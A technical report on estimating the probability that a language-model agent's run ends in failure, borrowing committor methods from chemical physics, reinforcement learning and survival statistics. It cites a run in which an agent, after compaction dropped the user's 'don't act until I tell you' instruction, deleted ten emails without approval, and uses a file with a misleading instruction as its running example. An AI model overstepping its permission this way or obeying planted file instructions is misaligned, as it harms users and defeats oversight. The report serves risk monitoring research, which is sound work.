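# Estimating committors for language-model agents whose behaviour depends on their full history

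## What a committor is and why an agent's history matters

A committor is the probability that a random process, starting from its present state, will reach one chosen outcome before another. The concept comes from chemical physics, where researchers simulate molecules that stay in one stable arrangement for a long time and then, rarely and quickly, cross to another. The committor measures how far along this crossing a given arrangement is. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009), in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, define it as the probability that a trajectory started from a given configuration reaches the final state B before the initial state A.

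A language-model agent is a random process too. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and software usually picks each token at random from probabilities that the network computes from the text so far. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a shell command or an email, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next action. Because tokens are picked at random, two runs that start identically can end differently, and some fail. A committor for an agent would be the probability, partway through a run, that the run will fail.

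The definition carries over from molecules to agents without trouble. The hard part is deciding what to count as the agent's "state".

### The definition and the one-step rule

Take a run that must end in one of two sets. Say it ends in failure if the agent deletes a file that the user told it to keep, and in safe termination if the agent finishes, or uses up its allotted steps, without having done so. The run is over the first time it enters either set. An agent that deletes the file and then restores it from a backup has still failed. Write *h* for the history of the run so far, meaning everything in it that can affect what happens next. The committor is then

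*q*(*h*) = P(failure | *h*),

with *q* = 1 once the run has failed and *q* = 0 once it has ended safely.

Between those two ends, the committor's current value equals its expected value after the next step. In symbols, *q*(*h*) = E[*q*(*h*′) | *h*], where *h*′ is the history one step later. Suppose the agent will next run the tests (probability 0.70, after which the chance of failure is 0.02), edit a settings file (0.25, then 0.10) or delete the protected file (0.05, then 1, because deletion counts as failure). The committor now is 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.089. Because of this rule, *q* has no predictable drift and changes only at steps whose outcome was uncertain.

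Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, explain how the rule makes committors easier to estimate. The older method, "shooting", launches many simulations from one configuration, follows each to its end and counts how many reach B first. With the rule, one can look for a function that has the right values at both ends and satisfies the rule in between, which requires only short pieces of trajectory. Weare and Dinner also write the committor as an expected reward, given only once, on entering B. That makes it a value function in the sense of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which is why papers on training agents are relevant here. For example, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, define a counterpart for language-model agents, the probability of eventual success from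 a state. It equals the probability of success after each action the agent might take there, averaged over those actions.

### The Markov property

A process has the Markov property, relative to some description of its state, when the present state determines the probabilities of everything that comes next, so knowing more about the past would not change any prediction. Otherwise, the process has memory relative to that description. The same process can have memory under one description and none under another.

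Molecular simulations have the Markov property almost automatically. At each step the program computes the new positions and velocities of all the atoms from only the current ones, perhaps with a random push added. Weare and Dinner therefore call an atomic-resolution simulation Markovian by construction, so long as all positions and velocities are available. Chemists seldom work with all of them. They follow a handful of variables, such as the distance between two parts of a protein, and leave out the surrounding water. The omitted atoms hold information about the past, so the future of the chosen variables depends on their history as well as their current values. Chemists then face the same problem as people who study agents, except that chemists can go back to the full positions and velocities, which give an exact state.

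The label "the agent is editing a file" can apply to two runs with very different histories. In one, the tests pass, the user's instruction to leave the settings alone is near the end of the context, and this is the agent's first edit. In the other, the same edit has failed four times, the agent has found an administrator's password, and the instruction is tens of thousands of tokens back. Suppose the first run has a failure probability of 0.01 and the second 0.31 (these numbers are invented). If the logs contain both kinds of run equally often, 16% of runs with this label will fail, but neither kind has a failure probability of 16%. The label also lacks the Markov property, because whether the agent goes from "editing a file" to "deleting a file" depends on how it came to be editing.

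### What the full history contains

For a tool-using agent, the full history has to include:

- the context, meaning all the tokens that the model will read at its next step: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's own earlier text and whatever tool results are still in view
- stored memory, such as notes or files that the agent can read back later
- the state of the environment, which takes in disks, databases, inboxes and running processes, and also anything about users or websites that will shape their replies
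- the remaining budget of steps, tokens, time or money.

The model's weights, the sampling settings and the software around the model are part of the process, so they stay out of the list as long as nobody changes them mid-run. Zhao and colleagues give nearly the same list for what they call a sufficient decision state: the environment state, the history visible to the agent and the remaining horizon. The horizon matters because an agent two steps from its limit has less opportunity to do damage than the same agent with two hundred steps left, even if the tokens in its context are identical.

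Defined this way, the process is Markovian in the full history by construction, because the definition includes everything that could matter. The difficulty is recording it all. A transcript alone may not show, for example, whether a backup exists of the folder that the agent is about to clear. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts from the limitation that agents do not observe the true environment state directly, and uses the interaction history as the state instead. This is formally sound, because a complete transcript keeps every earlier entry and its current contents determine the probabilities of the next one. But the resulting failure probability is an average over every environment that could have produced the same transcript, including those with a backup and those without.

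### When old context disappears

Agents that work for hours outgrow the context window, the most text the model can read at once. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes three remedies: compaction, which replaces the context with a summary; clearing old tool results; and memory stored outside the context. Other systems just drop older steps. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes agents that act on the current observation and a short window of recent steps. In *BLPO*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the input the model receives from the complete sequence of past interactions, including those outside the window.

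Text dropped from the agent's context stops affecting the rest of the run unless the agent stored it somewhere it can look again, or the text already changed the environment or influenced later text that is still in view. For example, an instruction the agent obeyed ten steps ago can still affect the run through the files the agent wrote, but an instruction not to do something usually leaves no trace.

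*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a run in which the experimenters asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first. Compaction then dropped the instruction and recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and when the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. This is a single illustrative run, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that compaction is a step in the run and that the one-step rule applies to it as to any other. The committor just after compaction depends on which summary was produced, and the committor just before is the average of those values over the possible summaries.

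Compaction also seems to lose some kinds of instructions more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. No strategy consistently beat the agent's default summary, including saving the old context to a file. Text saved this way stays in the full history because the agent could read it again, but the agent may not do so.

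In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tried to shrink the state by searching for short programs that update a compact record at each step. They gave the agent this record in place of its history. On two sets of text-based tasks, household chores in ALFWorld and elementary science in ScienceWorld, the record cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57% respectively. The altered agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than the full-history agent's, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. The record replaces the old context in the altered agent's full history, but it may not give the original agent's failure probability. Chittepu and colleagues require only that average success be maintained, and deliberately allow behaviour to change. Two agents with the same overall success rate can have very different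 chances of failure from the same point in a run.

### Activations and cached keys and values

Another candidate for a compact state is inside the model. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. The resulting vectors, one for each layer and token position, are the model's activations. Within a layer, attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. Every position produces a query, a key and a value. A later position compares its query with the earlier keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores these in memory, in the key–value cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

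With the weights fixed, the context determines the cache, apart from small rounding differences. The cache therefore holds nothing about the run that the tokens lack, and it is enough to go on generating text from the same point. (If a system discards old tokens but keeps cache entries that it computed while those tokens were present, the discarded text can still have an influence. Recomputing the cache from the shortened context removes it.)

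A single activation vector contains much less information than the full history. The final-layer vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token, but the token after that also depends on the cached keys and values. Two contexts could therefore produce the same vector and diverge a few words later. Neither the vector nor the cache includes the state of the disk or an unread memory file, except to the extent that the context reflects it.

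### Exact states and pooled states

If the full history is the right state, it is hard to collect many runs that share a history and count how many fail, because full histories almost never repeat. A different phrase in the agent's reasoning or a different timestamp in a tool result makes a new history.

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how quickly matching situations become rare as more of the history has to match. They trained small agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with eight runs per task from the same start and at most 30 steps per run. Their method judges an action by comparing it with actions taken from matching situations. When only the current state had to match, 90% of steps had at least one match. This fell to 59% when the previous state also had to match, and to 9% with four earlier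 states (19% in ALFWorld). The method matched only states, not the text the agent wrote between them, so matches on the full history would be even rarer.

Loose matching also has a drawback. He and colleagues found that credit estimates that ignored history deviated noticeably from those computed within groups with identical histories. But training on the identical-history steps alone failed, so they used a weighted mixture of loose and strict groups. This helped in most settings, though in WebShop with a two-step memory, dropping the history-matched groups gave slightly better results. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off between matching on the current observation, which mixes histories at different stages of progress, and matching on detailed history, which leaves groups too small to support an estimate. Replacing exact matches with a similarity threshold doesn't solve the problem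 either. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) points out that a threshold gives near and distant matches the same weight.

All of these papers estimate the value of actions during training, and none estimates the probability of a dangerous failure. Estimating that probability runs into the same counting problem, which gets worse as failures become rarer.

The other way to get repeats is to return to a chosen point, restore everything, and sample many continuations (new completions of the run, with the same agent and settings). Weare and Dinner give the standard error of the resulting estimate as √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*M*) for *M* trials. With *q* at one half, 100 continuations give an error of 0.05, which is often good enough. With *q* at 0.001, a thousand continuations give an error about as large as *q* itself, and reducing it to a tenth of *q* takes roughly 100,000 continuations for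 a single history. The environment must also be able to return to its earlier state, a requirement that Zhao and colleagues list among the main limits of their own branching method.

So exact states are right and expensive, while coarse states are cheap because they pool different histories, and may mislead for the same reason. Three choices of state recur in work on agents:

- The exact full history gives the prefix committor, the failure probability of this very run, at the cost of many continuations from every point of interest.
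- The model's activations give a vector that one can compare across runs, from which a small classifier called an activation probe predicts the outcome, with no assurance that the vector retains everything relevant.
- Coarse features of the transcript, such as a step label or a risk score, let ordinary logs supply many examples of each value, and yield an average that may fit none of the histories behind it.

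## What the mathematics says about each choice of state

A coarse label can cause two errors. It gives an average that may not fit any single run, and a model that treats the label as memoryless may get even that average wrong. An invented example with two kinds of run can show both errors.

An agent reads a file, edits some code and finishes. With probability 0.9 the file is clean, and the run then fails with probability 0.01. With probability 0.1 the file contains a misleading instruction, and the run then fails with probability 0.40. Any failure comes at the last step, after the edit. A log labels the steps "read clean file", "read misleading file" and "edit", and the state variable *z* is only the latest label. Once the agent starts editing, *z* no longer shows which kind of file the agent read, although the file's text is still in the agent's context.

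### Three committors

The prefix committor *q*(*h*) depends on the exact full history. Both before and during the edit, it is 0.01 for a run that has read the clean file and 0.40 for a run that has read the misleading one.

The projected committor averages *q* over all histories that share a value of the state variable:

*p*(*z*) = E[*q*(*h*) | *z*].

The estimate from logs is the share of visits to the label that belong to runs ending in failure. A run that visits the label five times counts five times. At "edit" the result is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049.

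The Markov-model committor takes more steps. First count how often each label follows each other label, and divide by the number of visits, which gives a transition matrix *T*(*z*, *z*′). Then find the numbers *m*(*z*) that satisfy the one-step rule for this matrix,

*m*(*z*) = Σ *T*(*z*, *z*′) *m*(*z*′), summed over *z*′,

with *m* = 1 at failure and *m* = 0 at safe termination. In the example, 4.9% of edits lead to failure, so *m*("edit") = 0.049. Both file labels always lead to "edit", so they get 0.049 as well.

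| Point in the run | Prefix committor | Projected committor | Markov-model committor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Has read the clean file | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.049 |
| Has read the misleading file | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Editing, after the clean file | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Editing, after the misleading file | 0.40 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

At "edit", the projected committor is correct as an average over runs but wrong for each individual run. Just after the file, the label identifies which file it was, and the projected committor is correct for every run. The Markov model still underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight after the misleading file and overestimates it by a factor of about five after the clean one.

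### Where the fitted chain goes wrong

The prefix committor obeys the one-step rule exactly. Averaging that rule over all histories with label *z* gives

*p*(*z*) = Σ *T*(*z*, *z*′) E[*q*(*h*′) | the run moved from *z* to *z*′].

The fitted chain keeps the transition probabilities of the exact equation but replaces the last factor, the average of *q* over the runs that moved from *z* to *z*′, with a single number for all runs at *z*′, wherever they came from. For runs that go from "read misleading file" to "edit", the correct value is 0.40, but the chain uses 0.049.

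The size of the resulting error follows from the two equations (this derivation is made here and comes from no source). Let δ(*z*) be the error from a single substitution, meaning the average of *q* one step after *z* minus the average of *p* one step after *z*. In the example δ is +0.351 after the misleading file, −0.039 after the clean one, and zero at "edit", because the next step from there is an end, where *q* is exactly 0 or 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

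*p*(*z*) − *m*(*z*) = Σ *N*(*z*, *y*) δ(*y*), summed over labels *y*,

where *N*(*z*, *y*) is the expected number of visits that the fitted chain makes to *y* when it starts from *z*. A small δ at a label that runs revisit fifty times can therefore add up to a large error. Positive and negative terms can also cancel.

Chemists have identified the same neglected term. *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory* (Lorpaiboon, Guo and colleagues, 2023) splits the exact committor into a part that the chosen variables can represent and a remainder. The remainder affects the first part over time, and a Markov fit sets this effect to zero. The paper's correction keeps some of the effect by using the variables at several successive times. The simplest version for an agent is to let *z* be the last two labels, so that "edit after misleading file" becomes a separate state. This completely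 removes the error in the example. In a real log, however, each added label leaves less data for each state, as He and colleagues measured in WebShop.

The more common remedy in chemistry is a longer lag time, which is the interval between the two labels in each counted transition. Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, explain that the lag must be much longer than the time a molecule takes to settle within a cluster, so that its exact starting point there stops mattering, and much shorter than the time it takes to leave. They warn that there may be no lag that meets both requirements. An agent's history may not settle at all, because a misleading instruction stays in the context until compaction or truncation removes it. In the example, a lag of two steps gives the correct 0.40 after the misleading file, but only because two steps reach the end of the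 run, so fitting a chain at that lag amounts to counting outcomes. Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner (2025), in *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate*, show that the rule holds exactly over several steps only if each trajectory stops when it first reaches an end.

Reinforcement learning has the same two estimators under other names. Monte Carlo estimation averages the final outcomes of the runs that passed through a state. One-step temporal-difference learning, TD(0), moves each state's value towards the value of the state that came next. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proves that when observations do not reveal the full state, Monte Carlo gives the true values averaged over the hidden states behind each observation. TD(0) instead gives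 the values of a different process in which the observations are Markovian states. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) states that on a fixed batch of data, TD(0) converges to the exact values of the maximum-likelihood chain, whose transition matrix is estimated from counts. With failure as the only reward and no discounting, Monte Carlo estimates the projected committor and TD(0) estimates the Markov-model committor.

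Allen, Kirtland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor of identical squares, and must turn up or down at the end according to the colour it saw. Turning up always reaches the goal after blue and never after red, but a model built on current observations predicts that it reaches the goal half the time. The junction corresponds to "edit" in the misleading-file example.

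Some estimators fall between the two. Russo, Copperman and Zuckerman (2020), in *Iterative trajectory reweighting for estimation of equilibrium and non-equilibrium observables*, compute committors without a transition matrix, by repeatedly setting each bin's value to the average value of all the bins that trajectories visit later. They say the method makes no Markov assumption and that its only error, apart from statistical noise, comes from dividing the space into bins. That error can be large when the bins are as coarse as "edit". In the misleading-file example, their procedure gives 0.22 after the misleading file if the trajectory fragments have three time points, and 0.365 if they have eleven (calculated for this report). Longer fragments are more accurate because more of the average comes from actual outcomes and less from the pooled value at "edit".

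Counting outcomes gives the right average, but fitting a chain lets us combine pieces of different runs. If only three logged runs went from a certain label to "edit", three outcomes are too few to estimate a failure rate. With a chain, we can also use the outcomes of every other run that reached "edit", if we assume that those runs were as likely to fail as the three.

### Why the overall failure rate still comes out right

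The fitted chain in the example gives 0.049 at the start, which is exactly the true failure rate. The two match because a first-order chain (one that uses only the latest label) reproduces the failure rate of the runs it was fitted to, however strong the memory is, provided that the runs are complete and the counts are unsmoothed.

The argument, made here, only needs bookkeeping. Take *n* complete runs and put an artificial label "start" before the first step of each. Let *C*(*z*) be the number of visits to label *z*. Every visit to a label other than "start" is an arrival from some previous label, and every visit leads to exactly one next label, because no run breaks off. The counts therefore satisfy

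*C*(*z*′) = Σ *C*(*z*) *T*(*z*, *z*′), summed over *z*, with *C*("start") = *n*.

Now let the fitted chain run from "start", and let *v*(*z*) be its expected number of visits to *z*. These numbers satisfy

*v*(*z*′) = Σ *v*(*z*) *T*(*z*, *z*′), summed over *z*, with *v*("start") = 1.

This is the same set of equations divided by *n*. Because every label in the log can lead to an end, the only solution is *v*(*z*) = *C*(*z*)/*n*. The chain's failure probability is the expected number of moves it makes into failure, Σ *v*(*z*) *T*(*z*, failure). Substituting *C*(*z*)/*n* for *v*(*z*) gives the number of failed runs divided by *n*.

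The argument doesn't use the Markov property, so it would hold even if the labels were unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Matching the overall failure rate therefore doesn't test a fitted chain's intermediate committors. In the example, those committors are off by a factor of eight, but the overall rate still matches because the errors after the misleading file (weight 0.1) and the clean file (weight 0.9) cancel: 0.1 × 0.351 − 0.9 × 0.039 = 0.

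The match holds only without smoothing, which adds a small number to every count so that no transition has probability zero. If one run in 10,000 failed at its last step, adding one count to each possible outcome of that step roughly doubles the estimated failure rate. The match also holds only for the runs used in the fit, since new runs will differ at least by chance.

Some runs break off before they finish, a problem medical statisticians have studied for decades. They follow patients through states such as remission, relapse and death, and lose track of some before the end, which they call censoring. Their standard tool, the Aalen–Johansen estimator, counts transitions at each point in time and multiplies the resulting matrices together. *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (Vilsmeier, Schmeller and colleagues,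 2025) applies it to patients whose data failed tests of the Markov assumption. This is valid because the estimated probability of being in a given state at a given time is consistent (it converges to the truth as data accumulate) without that assumption, so long as the censoring is random. According to *Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (2023), if everyone starts in the same state, the estimated probabilities out of that state are right. The guarantee does not extend to probabilities from a state that patients enter later.

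Datta and Satten published a proof of the result in 2001, but *Estimating state occupation and transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* (2020) objects that it relied on non-random transition intensities, which don't apply in non-Markov models. Overgaard had already proved the result another way in *State occupation probabilities in non-Markov models* (2019), starting from a simple identity for the probability of being in a state. *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator* (2026) gives a further explanation by rewriting the estimator as one that gives extra weight to the patients still under observation, with an added correction that uses the Markov model only as a working assumption.

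An agent run that uses up its steps is complete, because it counts as a safe termination. A run interrupted by a server crash is censored, probably at random. Censoring is most harmful when an operator stops a run because it looks dangerous, since the stopped runs are the ones most likely to fail. Even random interruptions can bias a chain that pools all steps of a run, because they remove more late visits than early ones, which gives early behaviour too much weight in the counts. The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this by keeping separate counts for each time.

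Statisticians also have a remedy for the intermediate states. *Estimating state occupation and transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* describes the landmark version of the estimator, which uses only the patients who are in the state of interest at a chosen time. The equivalent for agents is to fit a new chain to only the logged runs that read the misleading file. The same calculation as before then gives 0.40 after the file.

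*Unbiased estimation of equilibrium, rates, and committors from Markov state model analysis* (Russo, Copperman and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result in molecular simulation for the average time a molecule takes to get from A to B. Restarting each trajectory in A whenever it reaches B produces a steady flow, and the coarse steady-state probabilities are then exactly the sums of the fine ones, however the fine states are grouped. This makes the average time correct. But the paper also warns that a matrix built from trajectories that stop at both A and B, which seems the natural choice for estimating committors, gives biased estimates.

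A model with eight positions in a row, which Aristoff and colleagues use for other purposes, makes a convenient check. At each step a particle moves left or right with probability 1/3 each, or else stays put. Grouping the positions in pairs gives four clusters, with A the first and B the last. From positions 3 to 6 the true probabilities of reaching B before A are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A particle leaving A always enters at position 3, so its overall chance of reaching B is 0.2. Solving the one-step rule with the matrix that Aristoff and colleagues derive for trajectories from A to B gives the following values (the solution is worked out here):

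| Cluster | Average of the true committor over visits | Markov-model committor |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 3 and 4 | 0.286 | 0.200 |
| Positions 5 and 6 | 0.667 | 0.467 |

The model reproduces the overall chance of 0.2 exactly, because every attempt begins in the first of these clusters. But both of its values are wrong as averages over the clusters. If the matrix instead comes from a long equilibrium simulation, in which particles also return from B, the Markov-model value for the first cluster is 0.333, and even the overall chance is wrong. The overall chance matches only if the data are complete runs from the starting point of interest.

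### Splitting the error into three parts

A standard result about forecasts separates the kinds of error. Let *Y* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r*(*z*) be any prediction that uses only the state variable. Then

E[(*Y* − *r*)²] = E[*q*(1 − *q*)] + E[Var(*q* | *z*)] + E[(*p* − *r*)²].

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this decomposition as a special case of a rule for a broad class of scoring functions. The first term is the randomness that remains even given the full history. The second, the grouping term, is the spread of prefix committors among histories that share a label. The third is miscalibration, the squared gap between the prediction and the projected committor.

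At "edit", with a prediction of 0.049:

- randomness: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0329
- grouping: 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.01)² = 0.0137
- miscalibration: 0.

The total is 0.0466, which equals 0.049 × 0.951, the variance of an outcome with probability 0.049. The grouping term, 0.0137, is smaller than the randomness, but its square root is 0.117, more than twice the predicted probability. Under logarithmic loss, another common score, the grouping term is the information about the outcome that the full history adds to the label. In the example, this is 40% of the uncertainty that remains when the label is "edit", compared with 29% under squared error.

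The prediction of 0.049 is perfectly calibrated because 4.9% of the runs to which it applies fail. Recalibration, which adjusts predictions until they match observed frequencies, would therefore leave it unchanged. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that recalibration can reduce only the third term, and that reducing the second requires a different score or representation. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces the underlying observation to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives the example of a classifier whose predictions of 0.7 are right on average, although the true probability is 0.6 in one region of its inputs and 0.8 in another. It also proves that if the cases that share a prediction are split by any further feature, the difference between the groups' outcome rates gives a lower bound on the grouping term. This bound can be estimated from logs without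 resampling.

The decomposition also separates the error at "edit" from the Markov model's error one step earlier. After either file, the label determines *q*, so the grouping term is zero. But the prediction of 0.049 is miscalibrated by 0.351 after the misleading file and 0.039 after the clean one, so the average squared error is 0.1 × 0.1232 + 0.9 × 0.0015, or 0.0137. This equals the grouping term at "edit". Counting failures in the log separately after each file corrects the earlier error, because it gives the true rates of 0.40 and 0.01. The error at "edit" can't be corrected from the same log without changing the state variable.

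A failure probability computed from the transcript alone is itself a projected committor, because it averages over hidden facts such as whether a backup exists. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado handle this by adding another level, which divides what looks like pure randomness given the transcript into the effect of the hidden fact and the randomness that would remain if that fact were known.

### The same agent on a different set of runs

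A projected committor depends on both the agent and the set of runs. If a safety team builds a test suite in which half the runs contain the misleading file, the projected committor at "edit" quadruples to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.205, even though the agent and the prefix committor of every history are unchanged.

If the team tests the old prediction of 0.049 on the new runs, the randomness term is 0.1250, the grouping term is 0.0380 and the miscalibration term is 0.0243. Recalibrating to 0.205 removes the miscalibration but leaves the grouping term at 0.0380, almost three times its earlier value. The recalibrated prediction would also be far too high in ordinary use.

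The shift can also go the other way. If an engineer adds a filter so that only 1% of runs meet a misleading file, the projected committor at "edit" falls to about 0.014. Someone watching only this number might wrongly conclude that the agent had become safer at editing. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues point out more generally that the weights on the hidden states behind an observation depend on the agent's own policy, because its earlier choices determine which situations it reaches.

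If the log records which runs contained the misleading file, reweighting the runs can correct the projected committor. In the half-and-half test suite, giving weight 0.2 to runs with the file and 1.8 to the others brings it back to 0.049. Reweighting by "edit" alone can't do this, because every run has that label.

The right weighting depends on the question. Russo, Copperman and colleagues weight molecular configurations by how often they occur at equilibrium, and say that other choices would be hard to motivate. In the eight-position model, this weighting gives the cluster containing positions 3 and 4 a committor of 0.300, while counting only trajectories coming from A gives 0.286. Agent runs start and end, so they have no equilibrium. The natural weighting for estimating risk in deployment is the mix of runs that the agent will meet there. A test suite full of deliberately difficult cases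 has a different mix.

### Why an activation vector may not be a state

Suppose *z* is the activation vector at the latest token. The next vector also depends on the cache, so two runs with the same *z* can have different probabilities for the next vector.

In the misleading-file example, imagine the agent halfway through the edit, writing a closing bracket. The bracket is almost certain whichever file the agent read, and the final-layer vector at that position may be much the same in both cases. The instruction is still in the cache. A few tokens later, when the agent decides which files its command will touch, attention can retrieve it. A probe that reads the vector at the bracket may then do no better than 0.049, while a probe a few tokens later, on the same run, might give 0.40. Nothing happened to the run's true risk in between. (This is a possibility that follows from how transformers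 work, and only experiments can establish how often it occurs.)

The whole cache, together with the rest of the full history, is a Markovian state. But it ordinarily contains the same information as the context, so it repeats no more often than the context does. Each group contains only one history, which makes the grouping term zero but the grouping unhelpful.

The same objection applies to a single vector used at full precision. Perhaps no two contexts give exactly the same vector, in which case the vector identifies the context and is formally a complete record of it. A probe, however, treats nearby vectors alike, which lets it apply what it learns from one run to another. If the developer trains a probe to minimise squared error or logarithmic loss, its best possible output is the projected committor of whatever part of the vector it uses. That output therefore depends on the mix of training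 runs, as the number at "edit" does.

### Predicting the outcome and being Markovian

One might expect a state variable that predicts failure perfectly well to have the Markov property too, and the reverse. Neither follows.

The ideal predictor is the true prefix committor, *z* = *q*(*h*). All histories with *z* = 0.10 then fail with probability 0.10, so the grouping term is zero and nothing else about the past improves the prediction. Yet the series of values over a run can have memory. Suppose some runs rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and immediately execute a risky command, which sends *q* to 1 with probability 0.10 and to 0 otherwise. Other runs fall from 0.20 to 0.10 and stay there for another twenty steps before taking the same gamble. Knowing whether a run reached 0.10 from 0.05 or from 0.20 doesn't improve the forecast of its outcome, but it is needed to forecast the next value.

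This memory does not make the Markov-model committor wrong (another result derived here). Whatever the past, the expected next value of *q* equals its present value, so the numbers *m*(*z*) = *z* satisfy the fitted chain's one-step rule. The fitted chain therefore gives the correct failure probabilities, but it gets the timing wrong because it mixes the two kinds of run. It would predict that a run that rose from 0.05 may linger for a while, when the danger is immediate. This error could matter as much as the probability to an operator deciding how soon to intervene.

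The reverse case is more worrying for anyone who works from logs. If the log in the misleading-file example labels both kinds of file "read", every run has the sequence "read", "edit", end. The labels have no memory, because the past labels are the same in every run and so can't help predict anything. The projected and Markov-model committors agree at every label, but their shared value is 0.049, and no run has that failure probability.

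The labels in this case are Markovian with respect to their own past, but not with respect to the full history. Only the full-history property guarantees that the Markov-model committor equals the prefix committor. It requires the next-label probabilities to be the same for every full history with the same present label, which can't be checked from a table of label transitions.

Comparing the two coarse committors still catches many failures. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues propose measuring missing information by the gap between values computed in the TD(0) and Monte Carlo styles. They prove that the gap is zero whenever the observations are Markovian, and that if any policy makes it non-zero then almost all policies do. But the gap can also be zero when information is missing, as in their Parity Check example. An agent sees two colours in turn and then reaches a white junction, where the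 right direction depends on whether the colours belong to the same family. Neither colour alone is informative, so every observation has an expected reward of zero and the two estimates agree for every policy. Someone who remembered both colours could predict the reward exactly. Giving the agent a single bit of randomly chosen memory almost always produced a gap. Memory doesn't help with an agent log that omits the decisive fact, for example one that records only that a file was "read". Finding the hidden spread then requires other features of the history, or many continuations from the same point.

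## Evidence from molecular simulation

The discussion of errors so far has relied on algebra and invented numbers. Judging how much these errors matter in a real process requires knowing the true committor, and molecular simulation is the field that comes closest to this. A chemist can restore a saved configuration exactly, measure its committor by shooting, and compare the result with a committor computed from a few coarse variables.

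Russo and colleagues first tested their iterative method on a particle moving between two valleys separated by a hill. They launched trajectories from each position and counted the outcomes, and the method reproduced the resulting curve, which passes through 0.5 at the top of the hill. For a protein, launching enough trajectories from every configuration takes too much computation, so their second test used one 208-microsecond simulation of Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids that folds and unfolds repeatedly. The reference value for each bin was the fraction of passages through it that reached one of the two states, folded or unfolded, before the other, which made the reference itself a projected committor. The reference was also noisy, because Weare and Dinner count only 12 to 31 folding and unfolding events in that simulation, depending on how the two states are defined.

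Direct launching also usually averages over velocities, because chemists keep the atoms' positions but draw new velocities at random. The evidence is still better controlled than anything available for agents.

### Memory in the size of an ice nucleus

Water cooled far below its freezing point stays liquid until a cluster of ice-like molecules, called a nucleus, happens to grow large enough to keep growing. Most small nuclei melt again. Classical nucleation theory describes this process with one variable, *n*, the number of molecules in the largest nucleus, and assumes that *n* has the Markov property. Montero de Hijes, Falkner and Dellago tested that assumption in *Non-Markovian dynamics in ice nucleation* (2025).

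They simulated 12,800 molecules of a simplified water model at 222 K (about −51 °C) and a pressure of 1 bar. Under these conditions the model freezes within nanoseconds, so they could collect 300 independent freezing runs without pushing the system towards ice. They counted the system as liquid when *n* was below 10 and as ice when *n* was above 60.

Because *n* goes up and down, a run can pass the same size many times. For each chosen size, the researchers measured the time between successive upward crossings. They grouped the crossings by their order in the run (first to fourth, fifth to eighth, and so on), averaged the three intervals within each group and then averaged over runs. If *n* were Markovian, every group would have the same average interval, because the number of earlier crossings would carry no information. Instead, the intervals in the first group were up to nearly twice as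 long as those in later groups. Between crossings, the nuclei in the first group also shrank further and peaked at smaller sizes.

Because a longer return time doesn't prove that the chance of freezing is different, Montero de Hijes and colleagues estimated the committor at each crossing and averaged it within each group. The first group had systematically lower values than the later groups. They show this difference in a graph but don't give a number for it. A nucleus of a given size is therefore less likely to keep growing if it is among the first of that size in its run.

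The researchers estimated these committors with neural networks rather than repeated launches. They picked 2,700 configurations with *n* between 10 and 60, launched one trajectory from each, and trained ten networks to predict the outcome from features of the nucleus such as its size, its shape and how regularly its molecules are arranged. One outcome isn't enough to measure a configuration's committor, so the estimates also depend on outcomes from similar configurations. The difference between the groups is therefore a difference in predicted committors, and nobody has yet confirmed it by launching many trajectories from early and late nuclei.

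A short formula that they fitted to the networks' output shows roughly how much the committor depends on features other than *n*. Its inputs are *n*, a measure of crystalline order, and a measure of how tetrahedral the arrangement is. For a nucleus of 27 molecules with typical values of the other two features, the formula gives a committor of 0.51. If the order measure rises by 0.018, which is one unit on the formula's scale, the committor becomes 0.64, and if it falls by the same amount, 0.38 (calculated here from the published coefficients). An estimate based only on *n* would be about 0.5 in all three cases.

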